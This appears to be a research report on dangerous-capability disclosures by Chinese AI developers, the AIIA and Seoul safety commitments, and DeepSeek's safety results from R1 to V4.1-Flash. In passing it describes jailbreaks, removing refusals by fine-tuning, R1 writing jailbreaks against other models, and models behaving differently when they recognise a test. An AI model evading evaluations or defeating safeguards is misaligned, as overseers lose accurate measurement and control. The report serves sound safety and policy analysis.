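# What Chinese AI developers disclose about dangerous capabilities in their models

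## What a dangerous capability disclosure contains, and who the Chinese developers are

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could contribute to severe harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software, helping someone produce a biological or chemical weapon, or evading its operators' control. Developers of the most capable models test for these abilities, usually before release, and some publish what they find. Western developers mostly do so in a system card, a long safety document released with a major model. Chinese developers have relied more on the model card, a short description of a model, its uses and its limits, and on the technical report, a longer paper on how they built the model and how it scored on tests. For a long time, these documents contained little about dangerous capabilities. When the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit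 focused on AI risks, compared eight developers in November 2025, it found no mention of cyber or biological capability tests for DeepSeek's R1, Zhipu's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

A dangerous capability test gives a model a task that resembles part of a harmful activity and records how far it gets. In cybersecurity, the usual test is a capture-the-flag challenge. Testers build a system with a deliberate weakness and hide a short string of text, the flag, where only an intruder could read it. They give the model a command line and some ordinary hacking tools. Returning the flag shows that the model has broken in, and its score is the share of challenges it solves. Harder versions use a simulated network instead of a single machine. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on networks of 25 to 50 machines to see whether it could sustain a long operation across them.

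Biology tests have to stop well short of building a weapon, since nobody wants a model to complete such a project. In a typical test, the model reads about a laboratory procedure that went wrong and has to identify the cause and the remedy. This takes practical knowledge that textbooks leave out and novices lack. Testers may put the same questions to working biologists for comparison. Scores are less directly linked to harm than in cybersecurity, where a model captures a flag by carrying out a small break-in. Correctly diagnosing a failed experiment only suggests that the model could help someone doing laboratory work.

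### The eight parts of a disclosure

In a full disclosure, the developer would state which risk areas it covered, which tests it ran, how the scores compared with baselines, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and what threshold would have counted as dangerous. It would also report how well the safeguards held, what outside testers found, and what it decided about release and why. Even the longer Western documents have gaps. For example, Anthropic described its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in detail but had no formal threshold for cyber risk.

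Unless a disclosure lists the risk areas tested, a reader cannot tell whether a model did badly on a chemical weapons test or was never given one. Anthropic ran many biological tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but none for chemical risk, while Google covered biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some system cards also cover a model's ability to do AI research unaided, or its propensity to deceive, meaning whether it tends to deceive rather than whether it can.

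A developer needs to disclose more than the area it tested. Meta stated that it had run expert-designed evaluations of whether Llama 4 would help attackers with such weapons, but, as the Future of Life Institute noted, it disclosed neither their methods nor their scope, so readers have to take the conclusion on trust. Tests vary widely in difficulty (Google's cyber challenges ranged from undergraduate exercises to professional ones), so a score means little without the name of the test. The version tested matters too, because a test of an early version doesn't measure the model the developer releases after further training.

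A model's test score can only be interpreted against a baseline. A score of 40% on a virology test is weak if practising virologists average 80%, but if they average 25%, the model outperforms the people whose advice an attacker would otherwise need. Besides human experts, the baseline can be novices with a search engine. It can also be earlier models, which help to show whether the new one adds anything to what is already available.

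A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Trying to draw it out, with tools, prompts or extra training, is called elicitation. For its biology tests, Anthropic's methods included using a variant of the model that does not refuse requests and letting it reason at length. For its cyber tests, it gave the model standard penetration-testing software. If a developer does not describe its set-up, readers can treat the score only as a minimum and cannot judge how much more the model can do. Scores are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness, because it may then behave differently.

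Thresholds usually come from a frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules linking test results to safeguards and release decisions. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its framework. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning line for assistance with cyberattacks but had not reached the capability level above it. xAI published scores for Grok 4 without classifying them. If a developer sets no threshold in advance, it can call almost any score acceptable, and readers have no agreed standard for objecting.

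If a model has a dangerous capability, readers also need to know whether users can get at it. Testers check this by attacking the safeguards with rewordings, role-play and other tricks. A useful report gives the share of attempts that failed and the time and skill the testers needed. Without such a test, readers cannot tell whether the safeguards are strong or weak.

Outside testing matters because the developer has a financial interest in the result. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5's biological abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research worked on the misalignment tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without outside testers, readers depend on the developer's choice of tests and interpretation of the scores. Even with outside testers, readers need to know what access the testers had and whether they were free to publish.

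A disclosure can also explain how test results affected the release decision. For example, a developer might cite a test result as its reason for hosting a model behind filters and keeping the weights private. If the developer gives no reasons, readers have no evidence that the results influenced the release.

### Capability, refusal and content safety

"Safety" in a model report can refer to different tests, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests or how much harm it is able to do. Suppose a developer gives two models the same 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. One model knows little about computer security, and the other can break into a well-defended company network unaided. Both were trained the same way to refuse such requests, and each refuses 950 of them. The developer accurately reports a 95% refusal rate in both model cards, but a reader can't tell from the cards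 which model is dangerous.

The two models differ in the other 50 answers, which are useless from the weak model but may include a working attack from the strong one. They differ again when somebody finds a phrasing that the refusal training did not cover. Refusals can also distort a capability test. A model that declines to attempt a capture-the-flag challenge scores zero, just as a model that can't solve it would, so testers want a version that doesn't refuse.

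Content safety is also separate from dangerous capabilities. It concerns whether a model's output is unlawful, offensive, biased or politically forbidden. A developer can test for this thoroughly and learn nothing about whether the model can hack, because a program that breaks into a hospital's computers need not contain any obscene or seditious words.

Alibaba's account of its Qwen4-Max model illustrates the difference between these categories. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company removed training data aimed at boosting attack skills, kept data for defensive tasks such as finding and fixing software flaws, and added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Removing data is an attempt to lower capability, while safety training probably acts more on refusal. Neither step measures capability, and a model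 that can find flaws in order to fix them can also do much of an attacker's work. It would take a capability test to show how much removing the data reduced the model's attack skills.

### Why open weights change the tests

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers, study it and modify it. If the developer keeps them private, users reach the model through an app or a programming interface (API), and every request passes through machines that the developer or its partners control.

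That control allows the provider to run guardrails, which are filters around a hosted model that block dangerous requests or answers. Downloaded weights do not include these filters, so results from testing the hosted service with its filters on apply only to that service. A reader who wants to know about the downloadable model needs results for the model alone.

People who hold the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Refusal is a trained behavior, and fine-tuning can remove it at modest cost while leaving the underlying knowledge in place. The strong model in the example above would lose its 95% refusal rate but keep its ability to break into networks. A serious test of an open-weight model therefore includes malicious fine-tuning, in which testers retrain the model for harm, as an attacker might, and then measure what it can do. Protections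 that act on the knowledge itself hold up better. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards, while making a finished model reliably "unlearn" something is still a research problem.

If a hosted model proves more capable than it appeared in testing, its developer can tighten the filters or withdraw the model, but a developer cannot recall published weights that others have already copied. The software around models also keeps improving, so a model can become more useful to an attacker without any change to its weights. Developers who publish weights therefore have reason to leave a wider margin below the danger threshold, and to settle before release whether the model falls below it. Open release is not necessarily a mistake, because it also lets outside researchers run their own dangerous capability tests without the developer's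 permission. This matters a good deal when the developer has published no tests of its own.

### The developers

Many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). They soon had strong models of their own, which developers around the world now use. Eight companies matter most for this report, and by December 2026 they differed in how much they made freely available.

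- DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous in early 2025 with R1, an open-weight model trained to reason step by step. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*, describes V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, as its new flagship. DeepSeek now has a written policy on releasing weights.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and kept the weights closed. Its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, had been the first of the Max line with open weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Alibaba plans to open the smaller Qwen4 models.
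- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. On its Kimi site it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 as its most capable open-weight model of that size and promised the full weights by 4 November. It also reported having reduced the model's hacking ability, as described in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).
- Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models. Its flagship is GLM-5.4, from November 2026, and it has announced plans to open the weights "responsibly".
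- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, presented its flagship M4 in early December 2026. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, covered the event and do not mention whether the weights are open.
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026. The weights are open, under a licence that permits commercial use and modification.
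- Baidu, the search company, long kept its models closed and then turned to opening some of its flagships. It brought out a new model in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a review of the month that does not name it.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, publishes an open-source series of language models, Seed-OSS, alongside the Doubao models that run its consumer chatbot.

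Several of these companies now launch a hosted model first and publish the weights later. Moonshot waited eleven days and Tencent waited sixteen. Zhipu also released its hosted model in stages. It opened GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November and announced that the API would follow once a safety evaluation was complete, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). The API opened on 2 December, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). The order of events implies that the model passed, but readers can't interpret that result without knowing which tests it passed and at what threshold.

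A disclosure could do the most good before the weights are released, because the guardrails are still in place and the developer can still change its mind. When Tencent launched Hy4, it promised both weights and system cards, with a focus on cybersecurity and biological safety. It released the weights on 20 November with a safety evaluation card and fine-tuning resources, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). A card released with the weights can inform the people who download them, but outsiders can't use it to question the release beforehand.

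## The safety commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, six voluntary promises about managing the risks of their models. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) issued the text. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafted it and has handled the follow-up. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. The companies promised to test their models and to be open about them, but did not promise to test for dangerous capabilities in particular or to publish any test results.

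### The six promises

*Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), the English text in AGORA's online archive of AI governance documents, begins by committing each signatory to appoint an AI safety lead, set up a specialised team to assess risks, and manage those risks throughout development and deployment. Signatories also undertake to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" and to take "appropriate" safety measures when they open-source a model. The baselines could be much like the thresholds in a frontier safety framework, but the text doesn't define them. The Chinese wording is looser than "realistic". Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a reprint of the following year's version, describes baselines that fit "actual needs", and each company can judge its own needs. Companies don't have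 to publish their baselines.

In the second commitment, signatories promise to have red-teaming experts, who attack a model as a hostile user would, test it rigorously before every release or update. A dangerous capability test would satisfy this promise, but so would many other tests. For large models, the companies gave priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Customers use the models in these fields, where a failure might mean a wrong diagnosis or a bad loan. The priorities do not include cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons.

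Two further commitments protect the companies and their customers. Signatories promise to watch for data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt examples in the training data, and to encrypt operational data and control access to it. They also promise regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the company's own systems, and an emergency procedure for actual break-ins. This is the only part of the text that deals with hacking, and it covers only attacks on the company. Penetration tests don't measure whether a developer's model could carry out an attack.

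On transparency, signatories promise to "proactively disclose safety and security governance measures" and "provide clear information about the model's capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". They will also inform the public of potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means. A company could arguably keep this promise by describing its safety team and warning in its terms of service that the model makes mistakes. The English word "capabilities" also suggests broader disclosure than the Chinese term, *gongneng*, which usually means functions, the things a product does for its users. The testing clause uses a different word, *nengli*, for a model's abilities. Listing coding among a model's functions, for example, does not tell readers whether the model can write a working exploit.

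The last commitment is to study the risks of new applications and share the findings with the public. These risks include bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and in robots. This is the closest the commitments come to mentioning loss of human control, but a company can publish research on agents in general without testing its own next model.

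The word "severe" does not appear in the six commitments. The preamble refers to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges", and the closest wording in the commitments themselves is the phrase about baselines.

### Who signed

The best-known of the first signatories were DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. The other twelve were Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Ant Group, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, China Mobile, and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom. In the English list, DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest" and MiniMax appears under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu.

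Moonshot did not sign. It is the only one of the eight main developers missing, if Volcano Engine's signature counts for ByteDance.

Five more companies had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025): the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None is a leading developer of general-purpose models. The total was still 22 when CAICT published a research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), in January 2026, so Moonshot had evidently not joined by then.

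### Beside the Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul seven months before the Chinese companies signed theirs. Sixteen companies agreed to the Seoul commitments, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Zhipu was the only Chinese one, although the organisers had approached others, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) noticed their names on the British government's list on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed the AIIA text. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed the Seoul commitments by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute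 (2025).

The two texts overlap a good deal. In both, companies promise to red-team their models, report what the models can and cannot do, and support safety research. The texts differ most on what should happen when a model turns out to be dangerous.

| | AIIA commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of red-teaming | Performance, safety and reliability | Finding "severe and novel threats" |
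| Outside testers | No provision | External red-teaming; results from independent evaluators "as appropriate" |
| Thresholds | "Safety risk baselines", with no definition | Levels of severe risk that the company would find intolerable, with reasons and examples |
| If the risk is too high | A process for mitigation | No development or deployment if mitigation fails |
| Published framework | No provision | Due by the Paris summit of February 2025 |
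| Public transparency | Governance measures, capabilities, limits, potential risks | Capabilities and limits, and how the company is carrying out its commitments, with exceptions for risk and trade secrets |
| Open-source releases | "Appropriate" safety measures | No specific provision |

A developer might find, a week before launch, that its new model can break into a company network unaided. Under the Seoul text, as set out in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the developer should already have a threshold for this risk. It would compare the result with the threshold and add safeguards. If the safeguards could not bring the risk below the threshold, the developer would have to keep its promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under the AIIA text, the developer would follow its own process for mitigating risks and could then launch.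 It would have to tell the public about potential risks, but a general warning might be enough.

Unlike the Seoul text, the AIIA text has a line on open-source releases, which Singer pointed to. Chinese companies are especially strong in this area. Seoul signatories promised to protect unreleased weights but made no specific promise about weights they chose to release. For a developer that publishes its models, a serious rule on open release would matter more than most of the other clauses. The AIIA phrase "appropriate measures" is too vague to be that rule, but a company could build one on it.

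How well the baselines can substitute for thresholds depends on what the companies include in them. In its January 2026 report, CAICT, the institute in charge of the commitments, used Alibaba as its example of how a company sets basic limits, citing its compliance rules on personal information, content safety, model security and intellectual property. For how a company decides what frontier risk it will accept, CAICT cited OpenAI's framework, which has categories for cyber risks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. CAICT chose this American example a year after the signing, though some Chinese companies may have had similar limits in private.

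Companies that signed the Seoul text did not always publish a framework either. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list kept by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, includes twelve companies with published frameworks and six that agreed to the commitments but published none. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are among the six, as is France's Mistral AI. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025) that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its Seoul commitments. A month later, the Future of Life Institute reported that Zhipu had published a framework and was still putting it into practice. Zhipu may have published it in between, or the assessors may disagree about what counts as a framework.

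### What happens if a signatory does nothing

Breaking the AIIA commitments carries no formal penalty. The signatories accepted the oversight of "all stakeholders", so no specific body is responsible for checking compliance. They also set no deadline, as Concordia AI pointed out in its review of 2024, *AI Safety in China* (2025). The Seoul signatories, by contrast, had the Paris summit to work towards.

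CAICT followed up by asking the companies to submit details of their practice by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluation. Concordia AI reported that CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. The companies therefore had examples of fuller disclosure, although the text they had signed did not require it.

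The replies became public in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main annual AI event. Eighteen of the 22 signatories disclosed something about their practice, and CAICT and the AIIA published brief summaries of 43 practices on a website, covering team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures, among other things. Concordia AI judged the summaries fairly generic, with little detail about what any individual company did. DGA Group's *AI State of Play* (2025), a briefing from an international advisory firm, called the push for transparency a notable step towards credibility, though questions remained about how rigorous the commitments were.

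In its January 2026 report, CAICT gave the number of companies that had disclosed but did not list them. Since only five of the 22 had joined after December 2024, at least thirteen of the original seventeen must have taken part. Up to four may not have, and CAICT mentioned no consequences for them. No one had yet checked the disclosures systematically. CAICT wrote that the industry could in future use tests and work with third parties to ensure that companies' disclosures were true and that companies were acting on them. In July 2025, it had already named disclosure and test verification as its next steps.

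The Shanghai conference also produced a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. CAICT released it with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others on behalf of the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

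The first five commitments stayed the same, and a new seventh covers international cooperation. The research clause changed most. It now includes a promise to assess how people might abuse AI systems "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse "in high-risk scenarios". This is closer to dangerous capabilities than anything in the original, but the clause doesn't specify the fields or scenarios. At the same session, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The drafters therefore knew about these risks but left them out. The revision also dropped the original's references to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements".

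It isn't clear which companies, if any, the revised text binds. Its preamble presents it as an initiative of the association's members, which are mostly research institutions. DGA Group said the five newcomers had signed the original commitments. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this "second round". A reader commented beneath the article that no company had signed the revised text, because it was a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek had disclosed its practices in July along with other major companies. If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence means little, and no company has yet promised to assess misuse in high-risk fields.

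### Convergence, or promises too general to test

Singer made the case for convergence in January 2025, a month after the signing. He thought the AIIA text was probably drafted from the Seoul text, because the two are very similar and some of the wording is identical. He saw a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an international idea shortly before accepting the idea itself. In 2023, for example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first of the international AI summits. An idea with Chinese roots is easier to defend in Chinese politics, so a separate text need not mean that China rejects the foreign one.

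He also thought the promises had more weight than their voluntary form suggests. CAICT belongs to a ministry that also guides the AIIA. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups produced recommendations and a voluntary pledge that later became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects this to happen again has a reason to start complying early. CAICT has begun work on an industry standard for managing AI risks, which is some sign of movement in that direction. Much like the first of the six commitments, the standard covers how companies organise themselves, run their processes and control risks.

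Singer's argument is stronger on where the text came from than on what it obliges companies to do. He wrote that both groups of companies had promised red-teaming to identify severe threats. The Seoul signatories did, but the AIIA signatories promised only rigorous testing, and the priorities they listed were ordinary commercial uses. He recognised that the Seoul text centres on red lines and the Chinese one does not, and suggested that the government might find red lines too restrictive while it was relying on AI for economic growth. That is plausible, but it means that red lines may have been left out on purpose, in which case similar wording elsewhere doesn't show that the Chinese companies were moving towards the same commitments.

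Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text around the Paris summit, and two did. He was more cautious when he wrote with Elmgren and Guest in October 2025. They still thought the Chinese commitments closely mirrored the Seoul ones, but they called compliance the key indicator and judged that the Chinese ecosystem had taken little substantive action on global-scale risks.

On the more sceptical reading, the promises are so general that almost any conduct would fit them. A company that ran a content safety test before each release and published a paragraph about its safety team could fairly claim to have kept the clauses on testing and transparency. The Seoul signatories promised a particular document by a particular date, so METR can list those that have not published a framework, but nobody could draw up such a list for the AIIA commitments.

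Still, outsiders can test a vague promise if they first decide what would count as keeping it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* for eight commitments that companies had made to the American government in 2023. They wrote a detailed rubric and scored each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 53%. Researchers could score the 22 Chinese signatories in the same way. The American results suggest that patchy compliance is normal for voluntary commitments, so finding it in China would not by itself show that Chinese companies were less serious than American ones.

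The most useful evidence would be what signatories publish with their models. DGA Group expected companies to need more concrete evidence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, on cybersecurity and on autonomous systems, perhaps in system cards or technical reports. If signatories regularly published such tests, with baselines set beforehand, they would be doing much of what the Seoul text requires without having signed it. Evidence would be stronger if a signatory said it had delayed or restricted a release because of a test result, since it would have given something up to keep its promise. It would also help if CAICT checked individual disclosures and named the companies that fell short. If it only published more best practices without naming companies, that would support the sceptics.

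Even then, it would be hard to credit the commitments. Moonshot was not among the first 22 signatories, yet in 2026 it reported reducing its model's hacking ability, which goes beyond anything the signatories had promised. Competition, customers abroad or pressure from regulators could improve disclosure without a pledge. Evidence that the pledge mattered would include signatories changing their practice soon after signing, or citing the commitments when they published. The early evidence was discouraging. DeepSeek released R1 within weeks of signing, apparently without reporting any cyber or biological capability tests.

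## DeepSeek's model reports from R1 to V4

The revised R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports how often the model gave harmful answers, but not how much harm it could help someone do. The V4 model card (DeepSeek, 2026) has no safety results. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) reports scores for hacking ability, but no results on refusals or safeguards. None of the three documents includes a test of whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, defines a threshold for danger, or gives a reason for releasing the weights.

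| Part of a disclosure | Revised R1 paper, 2025 | V4 model card, April 2026 | V4.1-Flash report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Mostly content safety, with some questions on crime and cyberattacks | None | Cybersecurity |
| Tests | Six public benchmarks, in-house questions, jailbreaks | None | Three public benchmarks |
| Baselines | Other models | None | Other models |
| Elicitation | Jailbreaks, but no fine-tuning | None | Partly described |
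| Thresholds | None | None | None |
| Safeguards | Results with and without DeepSeek's filter | None | No tests |
| Outside testers | Some scores from a public leaderboard | None | None |
| Release decision | No reasons | No reasons | No reasons |

### The first releases

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. The two models share a base model, but DeepSeek gave R1 extra training in reasoning. Anyone could download R1 under the MIT licence, which places almost no limits on use.

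The safety report on R1 came after the January paper and includes some comparison scores from a leaderboard as of April 2025. People who downloaded R1 at launch therefore had to decide how to use it without these results.

Outside researchers published some results before DeepSeek did. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (April 2025) found that R1 gave harmful responses to a substantial share of unsafe requests, and found some evidence that it was much less safe than V3. The researchers also had R1 write jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safety training. These worked on R1 itself and on small models from Google and Meta. This was closer to a capability test than most safety research on R1, because it measured whether the model could carry out part of an attack.

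### The safety report on R1

The revised paper appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025 and made the journal's cover, according to Xinhua's *China's open-source model DeepSeek unveils AI black box, promotes transparency* (2025). The paper's supplement contains a safety report, which first describes the filter that DeepSeek runs around its hosted service.

The filter first compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends the exchange to V3 along with eleven safety standards, and V3's assessment determines whether the service withdraws the answer. One standard prohibits advice on hacking and on making weapons, drugs or controlled biochemicals. Many of the others cover content safety or consumer protection, such as profanity, bias, predictions of stock market crashes and promises that a chatbot can't keep. A dangerous request that contained none of the keywords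 would apparently never reach V3 for review.

DeepSeek then reported scores on six public benchmarks:

- Simple Safety Tests, on requests about such things as illegal items, fraud and self-harm.
- The Bias Benchmark for QA, on discrimination.
- Anthropic Red Team, which uses data from earlier attacks on a model.
- XSTest, on both harmful answers and needless refusals.
- Do-Not-Answer, on 61 types of risky request.
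- HarmBench, on harmful requests and copyright.

Four of the scores came from HELM, an independent leaderboard, and DeepSeek ran Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench itself. With the filter, R1 averaged 95.0%, slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (94.6%), OpenAI's o1 (93.6%) and GPT-4o (92.2%). Without the filter, R1's average fell to 85.9%.

That fall comes entirely from HarmBench, where R1 scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek gave a single score for each of the other five benchmarks and used it in both averages, so the averages understate the filter's effect on HarmBench, the only benchmark that tested it. DeepSeek attributed R1's weak HarmBench performance to copyright questions, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". That may explain much of it, but the report has no breakdown by topic. Hiding R1's reasoning raised the unfiltered score to 58.0%, which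 suggests that some of the harmful material was in the reasoning and not the final answer. Anyone who runs the downloaded model can read that reasoning.

The in-house tests are more informative. DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. The topics ranged from discrimination and family ethics to terrorism, drugs and cybercrime. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and DeepSeek found that its labels matched those of human judges on over 95% of a sample. To test jailbreaks, DeepSeek randomly combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

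| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions (%) | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| V3 without filter | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 29.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |

Without its filter, R1 was the least safe model in both columns, by a wide margin under jailbreaks. The filter cut the rate of unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts from 85.9% to 4.3%, mostly because the filtered service refused 87.3% of those prompts. DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages. Across them, R1's safety score was 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it, compared with 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

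DeepSeek describes these results more favourably in some places than in others. In the main text, it calls the safety of R1 itself "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's, but in the supplement it groups the same two models as "relatively unsafe". It also says in the supplement that R1 does exceptionally well on questions about illegal behaviour, which is fair only with the filter on. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of those questions, more than any other model in the comparison.

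The other companies' scores include any filters they run, so the comparison is a poor guide to whose safety training was best. It is more useful for judging the risk of open weights, because people download R1 without a filter. DeepSeek acknowledged that jailbreaks are a more severe problem for open models for this reason, and it advised developers to add a filter. A company building a customer service chatbot might well do so, but someone planning an attack would have no reason to.

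### Refusal without capability

R1's safety report does not measure capability. GPT-4o marked an answer as unsafe whether it contained a vague suggestion or a working plan, so the unsafe rates don't show how useful the answers would have been to a criminal.

In the R1 paper's ethics statement, DeepSeek warns that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more feasible to carry out. DeepSeek could have tested the claim about better reasoning by having specialists compare plans from R1 and V3 without knowing which model wrote them, but the paper reports no such test. DeepSeek also warns that further fine-tuning could undo a public model's protections, but it did not report fine-tuning R1 to see what it would then do.

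The paper's benchmarks give some indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, R1 scored 71.5% and V3 scored 59.1%. Human experts with web access did better than R1. The scores show that reasoning training improved R1's command of science, but they don't show whether R1 could help someone through the practical steps of making a weapon.

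DeepSeek also did not say that the refusal results affected release. It sorted the models into tiers with unsafe rates of around 5%, 10%, 15% and over 20%, and placed unfiltered R1, whose weights had by then been public for months, in the worst tier.

### V4 and its August update

DeepSeek followed R1 with V3.2 in December 2025 and V4 on 24 April 2026. V4 came in two sizes, Pro and Flash, both with open weights. The V4 model card describes the architecture, the licence, the intended uses and the training data. API customers must follow DeepSeek's terms of service, but the card's entry on acceptable use gives only the MIT licence for people who download the weights. The card contains none of the eight parts of a dangerous capability disclosure.

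The card's headings closely resemble those of the documentation form in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so European rules may be part of the reason the card exists. That would also help explain what the card leaves out, because the form mainly covers how a model works and what went into it.

The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is much longer, but no heading in its table of contents mentions safety. The evaluation headings cover standard benchmarks and practical work in Chinese writing, search, office tasks and coding. DeepSeek's page for V4-Pro on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, likewise gives benchmark scores and instructions for formatting prompts.

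In the V4 report, DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best models in reasoning by about three to six months. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, V4-Pro outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5. Anthropic had tested Sonnet 4.5 in simulated network attacks and run many biological tests on it, and it offers the model only as a hosted service. A model that is better at ordinary agent work could still be worse at hacking or biology, so DeepSeek's comparison can't replace such tests. But it was a good reason to run them, particularly because DeepSeek could not recall the model after releasing it.

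On 13 August 2026, DeepSeek posted an updated version, V4-Pro-0813. The chip company NVIDIA (2026), which hosts a copy, lists the original V4 report as the technical reference for the new version. DeepSeek published no dangerous capability results for the April version, and any such results would not have covered the August one. DeepSeek later commissioned an outside assessment of V4-Pro-0813.

### Hacking scores in the V4.1-Flash report

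DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 9 September 2026. The model's report includes dangerous capability results from three public cybersecurity benchmarks that DeepSeek ran: CyberGym, SEC-Bench Pro and ExploitGym. ExploitGym is the most directly linked to harm, because it tests whether an AI agent can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

| Model | CyberGym (%) | SEC-Bench Pro (%) | ExploitGym (%) |
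|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 88.1 | 62.8 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 83.3 | 56.4 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 76.7 | 30.9 | 1.8 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | – | 15.0 |
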